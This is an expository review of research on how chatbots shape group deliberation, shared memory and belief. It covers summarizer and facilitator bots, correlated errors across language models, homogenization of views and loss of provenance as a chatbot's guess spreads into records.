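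In the larger experiment, each of 225 groups had one round with a summarizer, one with a facilitator and one with neither. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The facilitator asked questions and had a list of problems to watch for, such as people drifting off topic or agreeing too soon. It stepped in most often because members had agreed early or had not given reasons.

Neither chatbot significantly increased agreement within the groups. The typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion, which left little room for improvement. The members also had the same information about the charities, so a facilitator had no facts to draw out that only some of them knew.

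The chatbots did change where the money went. People assigned 3.8 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women after discussions with the summarizer than after discussions without a chatbot, and 5.5 points less after discussions with the facilitator. The average share in a three-way split is 33 points, so the 5.5-point drop is about a sixth of that. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and with nine charities and two chatbots they had eighteen chances to find a difference by luck. But the result (p < 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for all eighteen.

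Parisi and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the chatbots often restated unusual proposals, which could change how a group allocates money. In a made-up example, one person suggests giving a charity 40% of the budget, another suggests 35%, and a third, thinking aloud, says "or even 10". The other two might have let this pass, but the chatbot then posts that the proposals so far are 40%, 35% and 10%. This is accurate, but it gives an offhand remark the same standing as two considered proposals. If the group averages all three, the charity gets about 28%, whereas the two considered proposals average 37.5%.

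A summarizer has to make choices like this even if it has no view. It decides which remarks count as proposals, what to leave out, which item comes first and when to post. The members then respond to the summary, and may find it awkward to reopen something it left out. In the March thread, a summary might correctly state that two people remember June and one remembers asking the client. But this makes a question of fact look like a vote, and it suggests that the two memories conflict. Both could be right, because the team might have provisionally chosen June and agreed to ask the client about it. If someone then saves the summary as minutes, that possibility will be missing from the record.

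Restating unusual proposals may not be the whole explanation. The facilitator shifted the money at least as much as the summarizer did, although its main job was to ask questions. Asking for reasons may also put some charities at a disadvantage, because a good case for them is harder to make in five minutes. To find out how much restating matters, researchers would have to vary only whether the chatbot repeats an unusual proposal. The experiment cannot show that the groups with a chatbot chose worse, because there is no correct way to divide money among these charities. It does show that a chatbot with no stated preference can influence a decision while the usual measure of agreement hardly changes.

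Most participants preferred having one of the chatbots to having none, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive. Inclusiveness was the second most common reason for preferring the summarizer, after its recaps, and for preferring the facilitator, after its questions. But the members' turns were no more evenly divided with a chatbot present, and members took slightly fewer turns, 14 per discussion instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

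That label is a little too strong. Right after each round, people rated how far they had felt heard, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a chatbot and 4.4 with either chatbot. So a chatbot did not make people feel more included at the time, and they mainly credited it with doing so later, when explaining which round they liked best. Counting turns is also a crude way to measure inclusion, because someone who speaks no more often than before may still have more influence if a chatbot repeats their point. And in the city experiment, where groups had five people instead of three, making it easier to stay quiet, and twice as long to talk, the facilitator did get more of the quiet members to contribute.

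The amount of text the chatbots wrote is another reason not to rely on what participants prefer. The summarizer wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the three people combined (128). In the smaller experiment, which compared three models with minimal instructions, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words, while the humans wrote 100. People liked GPT-5 mini and Gemini, which wrote a similar amount, better than Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much.

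### How members talk to one another

A chatbot can influence a discussion even when the members have decided to ignore it. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl, 2024), 20 teams of three or four people solved a puzzle over video while a voice assistant made occasional remarks. The assistant was either helpful or wrong, and sounded either human or robotic. People were 1.5 times as likely to talk about an object if the assistant had just mentioned it, and they picked up its names for things. When it was wrong, they still adopted its words for minor objects, although they knew it was unhelpful and did not trust it.

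Teams whose assistant was both wrong and robotic ended up with a fairly consistent shared picture of the task, perhaps because they could easily dismiss the assistant as an outsider. A wrong assistant with a human voice left people more confused. This comparison is tentative because there were only about five teams of each kind. The result about vocabulary is still relevant to the thread about March, because if the chatbot refers to "the June launch", the colleagues may start using the phrase while they are still arguing about whether there is one.

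A talkative chatbot may also lead people to say less to each other. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) analyzed conversations in which a GPT-4 agent joined a team as a full member. The agent did much of the guiding and planning but remained socially detached. In July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues reported a more direct comparison in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which Graffius (2026) describes in detail in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams of two students and a chatbot, and 17 teams of three students, spent 18 minutes on a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The chatbot talked more than anyone else and contributed the least new information. The students working with it responded less to one another and reported lower belonging and status than students in the all-human teams. They also felt less valued the more the chatbot dominated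 the chat.

Graffius points out that the teams with a chatbot also had one fewer person. Each student on those teams had one human partner instead of two, and so had fewer people to respond to and feel valued by. A fairer test would add the chatbot to a team of three people. The researchers also did not vary how much the chatbot talked, so its dominance may not have caused the lower ratings.

The chatbot in that study was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that played a fixed character and could send only very short messages. Current models might do better, although they vary widely. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) gave Gemini 4 Argon a teamwork score of 82.2 and the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 a score of 51.7. The partners in that benchmark seem to be other models, so the scores do not measure how people in a team would treat each other.

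A chatbot's manner can matter even if people do not realize that it is a chatbot. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) recruited 905 people for ten-minute text discussions in groups of three, without telling them that some groups included one or two AI teammates. Every member, human or AI, appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The AI teammates offered ideas but had no private facts. Some were supportive and tried to build agreement, while others were contrarian and questioned whatever the group was starting to agree on.

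Afterwards, participants identified 30.8% of the AI teammates as AI and mistook 27.6% of the humans for AI, so they could barely tell the two apart. The researchers compared the mixed groups with groups of three people. In groups of two people and a contrarian AI, members reported lower psychological safety, meaning they felt less able to take risks, raise problems or make mistakes without the others holding it against them. The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation. Trained raters, who did not know which groups included an AI, also gave these discussions lower marks for quality. A supportive AI teammate raised the marks for quality but did not reliably change psychological safety.

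Performance did not follow the same pattern, which complicates the case for supportive chatbots. In one task, people ranked salvaged items by how useful they would be after a crash in a frozen wilderness, and their answers could be compared with an expert ranking. They ranked the items alone, discussed them, and ranked them alone again. People with a contrarian teammate improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than those in all-human groups, and people with two supportive AI teammates improved by 0.62 standard deviations more. There was no reliable gain on the other two tasks, discussing an ethical dilemma and inventing a movie plot.

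An unpleasant discussion can therefore leave people with better answers, at least when one answer is better than the others. The apparent contradiction may arise partly because raters judged quality from the group chats, which included the AI teammates' own messages. A supportive agent that builds on others' ideas would raise such a score by itself. The loss of psychological safety is still a concern for anyone who wants a group to pool its knowledge. In a hidden profile, someone has to mention a fact that nobody else can confirm and that counts against what everyone prefers. People who expect criticism may keep such a fact to themselves. Yan and colleagues did not test this, since none of their tasks gave members different facts.

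Workplace chatbots normally appear under their own names, so a team will seldom include one posing as a person. More often, a colleague consults a chatbot privately and pastes its wording into the thread. The others would then be reacting to the chatbot's tone as if it were the colleague's. Researchers who design a chatbot to disagree openly with a group are testing a different situation, because the members can discount its objections or blame the machine for them.

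All of these studies observed people over a single session, and some reactions change with practice. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams over five weekly sessions with a chatbot called Alex Ivy. In nine teams, it acted as a contrarian, questioning quick agreement. In the other eight, it acted more as a facilitator, inviting quiet students to speak and pointing out contributions others had overlooked. It took only about 30% of the turns.

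Students with the facilitating version rated their chatbot less helpful in every session than students with the challenging version did. They also rated their teamwork lower at first, but higher by the end. Drawing people out may take several weeks to improve teamwork, since the others have to get used to hearing from them. But the ratings came from a three-question measure of modest reliability, and no team worked without a chatbot, so some teams might have improved as much on their own. If the pattern is real, a manager who picked the chatbot that students found more useful after the first week would have picked the one whose teams later rated their teamwork lower.

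## When everyone consults the same source

In those experiments, the chatbot took part in the discussion, where everyone could see what it contributed. People can also consult one privately beforehand. Suppose each of the four colleagues asks a chatbot whether the team moved the launch to June, gets the answer yes, and writes "June" in the thread. Their manager sees four people agree, but if the chatbot was guessing and all four relied on its answer, their agreement is no better evidence than a single guess.

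Agreement is normally good evidence because people who work separately seldom all make the same mistake. If five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will give the same answer to only 17% of the questions. When they do, they will be right 98.6% of the time. If all five instead repeat the answers of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, they will agree on every question and be right on 80% of them, and nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the five worked separately or copied the chatbot.

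### Counting independent opinions

Mistakes that tend to occur together are correlated errors. A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much they reduce the value of extra opinions:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between pairs of people's errors. It is 0 if one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. Averaging n independent estimates reduces the variance of their random error to 1/n. Averaging correlated estimates reduces it less, and the formula gives the number of independent estimates that would reduce it by the same amount.

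For five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent people is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Adding more people with equally correlated errors barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

### Five votes and a chatbot

A majority vote shows how this can make a group less accurate. Suppose again that five people are each right 70% of the time, that each question has two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. At least three of them are right 83.7% of the time (exactly three 30.9%, four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%). Suppose also that the chatbot is right 80% of the time, gives everyone the same answer, and makes errors unrelated to theirs.

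| What the five voters do | Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 70% | 83.7% |
| All copy the chatbot | 80% | 80% |
| Switch a third of the time when the chatbot disagrees | 73% | 84.1% |
| Give one person's vote to the chatbot; the other four answer alone | 70% | 86.3% |

If everyone copies the chatbot, each person's accuracy rises by ten points, but the group's falls by nearly four. The group does best when the chatbot replaces one member and has a single vote. At least three of the other four members are then right 65.17% of the time, which is enough for a correct majority. They split two against two another 26.46% of the time, and the chatbot's vote is right in 80% of those cases, so the group is right 86.3% of the time overall.

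Copying the chatbot is more accurate than a vote among five independent people once the chatbot is right more than 83.7% of the time. To beat a vote among four people and the chatbot, it has to be right more than 88.6% of the time. Even then, the people's own answers are worth keeping. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a group that overrules it only when all four people independently disagree with it is right 91.7% of the time.

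The threshold also depends on the size of the group. Three people who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority vote, so copying a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would help them slightly. Fifteen such people would reach 95%, so copying the chatbot would lower their accuracy by 15 percentage points. This fits the earlier finding by Fügener and colleagues that AI advice helped small groups but could harm larger ones.

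People rarely copy everything. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 32.7% of the time. The third row of the table uses a rate of one third, and at that rate the group does slightly better than people who never consulted the chatbot. By the same calculation, it does worse than them once members switch about 40% of the time. So occasional deference does little harm in this example, but people may well defer more often to a fluent chatbot than to a label on a picture.

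In a real group, the four colleagues' errors would be correlated even without a chatbot, because they went to the same meeting and probably share expectations about how meetings end. Their majority would therefore be right less often than the formula for independent voters suggests. A chatbot with accurate minutes should easily do better than that majority, but one with only the thread would not add an independent vote.

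### Does a second chatbot help?

The colleagues might try to avoid the problem by consulting chatbots from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models' answers differ by examining the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

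Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Overlapping training material may be part of the reason. The mistakes that accurate models still make may also be mostly tempting ones, which any capable reader might make.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number of opinions to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have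 been right more than 99.9% of the time.

The test counted the answer most of 100 people chose as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But that doesn't explain much of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes on the same kind of task. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies.

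For a team that wants one chatbot to check another, accuracy may matter more than the maker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

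Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights and found an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With a correlation of 0.36, both checkers would accept 9.8% of false claims, and with 0.26, 8.2%. But if each checker accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept just 4.2%, even with a correlation of 0.36.

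The measured difference was even smaller, with pairs of models from the same family sharing errors on 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families on 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues got these figures by reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, and a second way of reading that activity showed no benefit from mixing families. The models shared more errors overall in their text, which is all a user sees.

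All these measures compare models two at a time, which can hide how often a whole set fails. If three people are each wrong half the time and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of questions, an eighth, or none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports results for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the questions, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations.

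That 5.2% is only 17 questions, and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong. Chen got a higher figure, 12.7%, from graduate-level science questions asked without their usual multiple-choice options, which is closer to how people question a chatbot.

People also don't discount such agreement enough. In the experiments in *More Isn't Always Better*, people made more accurate decisions with advice from a small panel of AIs than with advice from one, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too much on the AIs when they mostly agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

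### Do people become more alike?

Homogenization, a fall in the variety of people's memories, beliefs or arguments, is a more lasting worry than copied answers, which need not change how anyone thinks. In the opinion paper *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) review other people's research and argue that homogenization is already affecting how people write, what views they take and how they reason. In one study they cite, essays and posts became more alike after a language model had polished them, and it became harder to tell an author's age, politics or personality from the text. In other studies, people with help from ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more similar.

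Much of this evidence, like the Procter & Gamble experiment, concerns what people produce while a model is helping them, not what they know or believe. Sourati and colleagues also suggest that chatbots could align the memories of millions of people at once, but they are extrapolating from how conversation aligns memories in small groups of people. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett reports that Sourati also suggests people who never use chatbots will feel pressure to sound like those who do. This is plausible, but the review offers no direct test of it.

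Two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people provide stronger evidence that an AI can change beliefs as well as text. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about a social issue while a writing assistant suggested sentence completions that favored one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved toward the side the assistant favored. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale.

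Participants mostly did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before and after, "and nothing helped". The experiments show that a biased assistant can change people's views, but the researchers chose the bias, so the results don't measure how biased ordinary assistants are.

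A shift of this kind is also slightly different from homogenization. If everyone moves half a point in the same direction, their views still differ as much as before. Variety falls only if the people who started furthest from the assistant's view move the most. But on a question of fact, a uniform shift would do damage too. Pooling many people's estimates works because some are too high and others too low, so it cannot remove an error they all share.

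People may not regain their independence when they stop using a chatbot. The experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* had people classify images in a simulated medical task with help from a fictitious AI that made a systematic error. People made the same kind of error when they later worked without it. If chatbots have this effect too, team members who consult the same chatbot for weeks and then write down their views alone will give answers that look more independent than they are. The experiments tested people individually and did not pool their answers.

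### Groups made only of models

Groups of language models are an extreme case of relying on the same source, since their members can share the same training and instructions. People who consult the same chatbot still have their own memories, so groups of people should be less uniform than groups of models.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in a simulated chat room. In one task, the models looked at photographs of a jar and estimated how many small disks it held. Each first answered alone, and then the three exchanged short messages until they agreed on a number. The average of a group's separate estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the number the group agreed on was off by a factor of about 2.5. Groups of three copies of one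 model gained nothing from deliberating, either in this task or in a second one, which was to predict which of 100 research papers human reviewers had accepted for a conference.

However, Gemini alone estimated the disks more accurately than the mixed groups did, and Claude alone predicted the reviewers' decisions more accurately. Anyone who knew in advance which model was best at a task should have used only that one, but the best model differed between the two tasks, and people asking about something new will seldom know which to pick.

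The lack of variety is easier to see on questions without a right answer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents deliberated on twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Before deliberating, every agent filled in the same survey as the citizens. The average distance between members' answers was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for the agents, roughly a third as much. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5.

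The runs exaggerate the similarity somewhat, because they used a setting that removes the random variation in a model's answers. The agents also differed more when Flechtner gave each one a set of values drawn from real citizens' answers, which raised the distance to 27.7, above the human figure. But their reasoning did not improve, at least as measured by how consistently their policy choices followed from the considerations they accepted. This was a pilot with only 60 deliberations, but it gives reason to doubt that assigning a chatbot several personalities amounts to consulting several people.

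Agents that share a model can still hold different facts, as the members of a human team do. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that test whether such agents pool what they know. The researchers tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. A single agent with all the facts chose the best option 80.7% of the time, but when the facts were divided among several agents, they chose it only 30.1% of the time after discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, while some versions of GPT-5 hardly improved through discussion.

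The agents struggled almost entirely because they didn't share all their facts. On three of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents succeeded 23.3% of the time. Telling them to share everything raised the success rate to 46.7%, and making each agent disclose all its facts before the discussion raised it to 96.7%. Adding an agent that summarized the discussion did not help. Instructing one agent to disagree raised the rate to 49.2%, but instructing two or more to disagree helped less.

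In the experiment with the three cities, people failed at a different point from the agents, since many groups had the facts they needed and still chose wrongly. The agents seem to have changed their first choice readily once they had the evidence, so their remedy might help a team of people less. Results from groups of models are therefore a poor guide to how people with a chatbot will decide, even when the task is the same.

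### Telling learning from copying

Some convergence is good. If a chatbot shows five people why they were wrong, they will agree more because they know more. Suppose the five voters learn enough from it that each is right 80% of the time without its help, and their remaining mistakes are unrelated. Their majority will then be right 94.2% of the time. If they all copy the chatbot instead, each voter and the majority will be right 80% of the time. A study that scored only individuals would find the same ten-point improvement in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to pool the answers and score the group.

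Researchers can also separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones, as Shao (2026) did in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and replayed the discussions with AI agents. Each agent started from one participant's initial answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. When agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash replayed those discussions, 85% of the groups reached full agreement in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

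On the original puzzle, the reasoning agents seemed to be learning, since 84% of their groups agreed on the right answer and only 12% on a wrong one. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "candle", keeping the logic the same. The groups agreed just as often, but now 74% agreed on a wrong answer. High agreement in these groups therefore can't be taken as a sign that they have found the right answer.

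In another of Shao's tests, the agents could not see one another's messages, yet 91% of the reasoning groups still ended up unanimous, compared with 31% of the chat groups. The reasoning agents needed little persuasion to agree because they already shared a way of reaching the answer. A study of people could similarly have some members consult a chatbot without talking to the group, to separate the chatbot's influence from the members' influence on one another.

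In experiments with people, researchers could also have the chatbot give wrong answers to a random selection of questions. People who copied the chatbot would agree with one another as much on those questions as on the rest, whereas people who had learned to judge the subject would more often reject the wrong answers. A later test on new questions, without the chatbot, would show whether it had a lasting effect on people's answers. Researchers would have to count shared mistakes as well as correct answers, because people can learn biases as thoroughly as they learn facts.

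People also need to agree so that they can coordinate, even when the shared answer may not be accurate. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that variety makes communication and coordination harder. For some purposes, any common answer will do. The four colleagues need one date in the project plan, even if it is provisional. If their private accounts still differ after they settle on one, the group has coordinated without losing the memories that might later correct the date.

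## How a chatbot's claims spread and return as records

Once June is in the project plan, even provisionally, people who never saw the argument will read it, repeat it and copy it into other documents. Someone who checks the date a few weeks later may find that every document agrees, because the date in all of them came from one reply in the thread.

### From a guess to a citation

Suppose the chatbot had only the thread to work from when the four colleagues asked it in May. Two of them had written that they remembered June, so it replied that the team seemed to have moved the launch to June. The next day, the latecomer told a designer in another department the date. A week later, the designer mentioned it at a planning meeting, where an AI note-taker was writing the minutes. At the end of the month, a new manager asked the chatbot when the launch was and when the team had chosen that date.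 This time the chatbot found the minutes and cited them.

| Step | Wording | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply in the thread | "It looks like the team moved the launch to June in March." | That the reply only restates two members' messages |
| Latecomer to designer | "We moved the launch to June in March." | The chatbot, and the doubt in "it looks like" |
| Minutes of the planning meeting | "Launch: June, as decided in March." | Who said so |
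| Chatbot's answer to the manager | "The team decided in March to launch in June," with a link to the minutes | That the minutes come from a different meeting, two months later |

Nobody in this chain did anything unusual, since people seldom explain how they learned a date and the note-taker recorded what the designer said. But by the end, the claim has lost its provenance, the record of its source and the evidence for it. The later versions also omit the third colleague's memory of a plan to ask the client.

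The manager could now count four sources for June: the latecomer, the minutes, the project plan and the chatbot. If the sources were independent, each was right 60% of the time, and the manager first thought June as likely as not, their agreement would make June about 84% likely. But all four come from the same reply, so June is only 60% likely.

The link to the minutes helps less than it seems to, because a manager who follows it will find June recorded there. To trace the claim further back, the manager would have to notice the date of the minutes, find out who supplied it, and then ask the latecomer, who may have forgotten that the claim came from a chatbot. After a week, many of the people Zindulka and colleagues tested could not reliably tell a chatbot's ideas from their own.

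### How memories converge across a network

The designer learned the date in one conversation and passed it on in another. *Mnemonic convergence in social networks* (Coman, Momennejad and colleagues, 2016) studied how such chains of conversations make a community's memories more alike. Princeton University's *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers divided 140 people into communities of ten, and everyone read about four fictional volunteers, such as Rachel, who worked on environmental protection in South America. Each person first typed out their memories alone, then discussed the stories online with three other members in turn, for two and a half minutes each, and then typed out their memories alone again.

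The researchers measured how much the members' memories overlapped before and after these chats. Geana, Duker and Coman, in *An experimental study of the formation of collective memories in social networks*, give a simple formula for any two people:

similarity = (items both remember + items both forget) / all items studied

If two people study 34 items, and both remember 18 of the same items and both forget 6 of the same items, their similarity is 24/34, or about 0.71. A community's mnemonic convergence is the average similarity across all pairs of its members. The score measures agreement rather than how much people remember, so a community whose members all recalled only the same three items would score 1, the maximum.

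In the 2016 experiment, people's memories became more alike after the chats, even those of members who had never talked to each other. Momennejad (2022) explains in *Collective minds* that the effect weakened as the number of conversations separating two people grew. Communities whose members talked mostly within a subgroup converged less than those where conversations were spread across all ten members, because the subgroups left some members further apart.

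Later experiments make the effect of subgroups less clear. Geana and colleagues analyzed nine networks of sixteen people and found the opposite: convergence rose by 0.089 in networks with tight subgroups and by 0.040 in the others. In their subgrouped networks, the people who linked the subgroups talked first, and what they discussed could then spread within each subgroup. Momennejad, Duker and Coman tested the order of conversations directly in *Bridge ties bind collective memories* (2019). Convergence rose by 0.22 when the linking members talked first and by 0.18 when they talked later, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). A conversation between departments may therefore matter more if it happens early, before people in each department have settled on their own version.

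Geana and colleagues also found that the memories members of a network later shared were closer to the initial memories of people who linked its parts (a correlation of 0.43) and of people who talked early (0.64). A chatbot that several departments consult at the start of a project would both link parts of the network and talk early.

Networks can share false memories too. In *Social Network Structure Shapes the Formation of True and False Memories*, Valle, Krizovenska and colleagues (2025) had 170 people, in networks of ten, study lists of related words, such as "wind", "breathe" and "fresh", which all suggest the unlisted word "air". After three chats, people recalled more of the listed words and more of the unlisted ones. Recall of the unlisted words seemed to increase more in networks without subgroups, but this difference was also borderline (p = 0.056). Everyone took part in the chats,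 so some of the overall increase may have come simply from trying to recall the lists again.

### A speaker everyone hears

None of these networks included anyone who talked to everybody. In the 2016 communities, some members were as many as five steps apart. If a chatbot gave everyone the same answer, any two people would be at most two steps apart through it. But if people consult it in separate private chats, it normally works like a broadcaster, passing on its own answer rather than what other members said.

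Vlasceanu, Morais and colleagues (2020), in *The Synchronization of Collective Beliefs*, tested the effect of a human broadcaster on 168 people in fourteen networks of twelve. Everyone rated how much they believed 24 statements about raising children, some true and some common myths. Members of half the networks then heard a recording of a supposed previous participant recalling eight of the true statements. Everyone then had three or four short chats about the statements and rated them again. The table gives changes in belief in standard deviations of each person's own ratings.

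| | Heard the speaker | Did not hear the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled in the chats: the eight statements | 55% | 25% |
| Recalled in the chats: the other sixteen | 27% | 32% |
| Change in belief: the eight statements | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Change in belief: the other sixteen | −0.15 | −0.06 |

The speaker influenced both what people believed and what they talked about afterwards. Pairs of members were also more likely to raise their ratings of the same statements. A week later, among the 115 people who responded, ratings of the eight statements were still up by 0.29, compared with 0.14 in the networks without the speaker. Conversation had strengthened the speaker's immediate effect, but the added effect of conversation was no longer statistically significant by then.

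Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that people came to believe the omitted statements less, but their scoring can show only a fall relative to the other statements. It sets each person's average rating across all 24 statements to zero, both before and after. If eight statements rise by 0.30 on average, the other sixteen must fall by 0.15, which is exactly the reported fall. People may therefore have believed the omitted statements as much as before. An earlier experiment described in the paper gives better evidence, because individuals also rated statements on subjects the speaker never mentioned. Compared with those, the related statements that the speaker left out became less believable.

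A chatbot should have a similar effect on what people discuss, since it can also give a whole network the same few starting points. Its effect on belief is harder to predict. The speaker in the recording seemed to be an ordinary participant and said only true things. A chatbot may be wrong, and people may treat it as an expert or distrust it.

### Replies that fit the reader, and suggestions that move people

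A chatbot can also give each person the same claim in different words. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale, then read three responses to it. In the control condition, all three came from other participants. In the other condition, one came from a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini, and participants knew only that a chatbot might be present. The researchers told the chatbot whether the statement was true. It drew on news articles and adapted its argument to the sources and style the reader was likely to prefer.

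People who saw the chatbot's response moved an average of 0.35 points closer to the truth, compared with 0.10 points for the control group. One table in the paper reverses the two labels, but the text is clear. Nobody saw an untailored chatbot reply, so this modest gain may have little to do with personalization. The chatbot also always had the right answer, while the control group's third response came from a person who could be wrong. Still, the experiment shows that an accurate reply can help when people read it alongside other opinions. The researchers warn that a similar chatbot could spread falsehoods in the same way.

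After each round, participants chose three of six respondents to follow, and one of the six was always the chatbot. Proma and colleagues emphasize that 70.2% followed it at least once, but this is below the 87.5% expected if people had chosen at random in each of the three rounds. About 38% followed it in all three rounds, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, so some people wanted to keep it, or at least did not bother to drop it.

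People with the chatbot also followed other participants whose beliefs were more accurate. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot changed whom people sought out, but it may partly reflect who was available, since the other participants in that condition had also been reading accurate replies. Those replies could also mislead people about how much evidence there was. Two members who compared replies might see different articles and arguments and not realize that one system had written both replies.

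Other chatbots help people write to one another. Huq, Claggett and Shirado studied how such help affects who talks to whom in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (2025). In 60 sessions, 557 people discussed a controversial political topic in small groups. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could stay, join another group or start a new one. Some wrote without help. Others got suggested messages from GPT-4o that they could send with one click. The suggestions either helped them express their own view ("individual" help) or also took account of what others in the group thought ("relational" help).

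The researchers measured how strongly people with similar views ended up in the same groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. With relational help, this clustering fell by 0.135, a significant difference from the sessions without help. People changed their position on the topic in only 6.4% of cases, so the groups became more mixed through people moving between them. Relational help made messages friendlier, and people who sent many friendly messages tended to end up in groups with more varied views.

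Individual help did not significantly change clustering compared with no help, but the average views of different groups moved further apart, so the result is less clear than the abstract suggests. If relational help has the same effect in workplaces, more people might hear a doubtful claim from someone who disagrees with them, which could make errors easier to catch. But Huq and colleagues studied political opinions, not whether groups corrected factual mistakes.

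In their experiment, GPT-4o wrote 45.1% of the messages people sent with individual help and 37.0% of those they sent with relational help. People changed the wording of fewer than 4% of the suggestions they sent. Anyone who later quoted one of GPT-4o's messages would probably credit it to the person who sent it.

### Asking Grok in public

When people tag Grok under a post on X, the question and the answer are public, so researchers can study this use on a large scale. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, Grok's first months in X's threads. A language model sorted the requests by purpose. The most common purpose was general information (36.6%), followed by checking whether something was true (17.8%), debate (12.5%) and humor (9.9%). About 80% of the requests were replies in an existing thread.

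Most of Grok's answers reached few people. The typical answer had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of the users asked Grok only once in the sample, but some of them probably asked other questions that it did not include.

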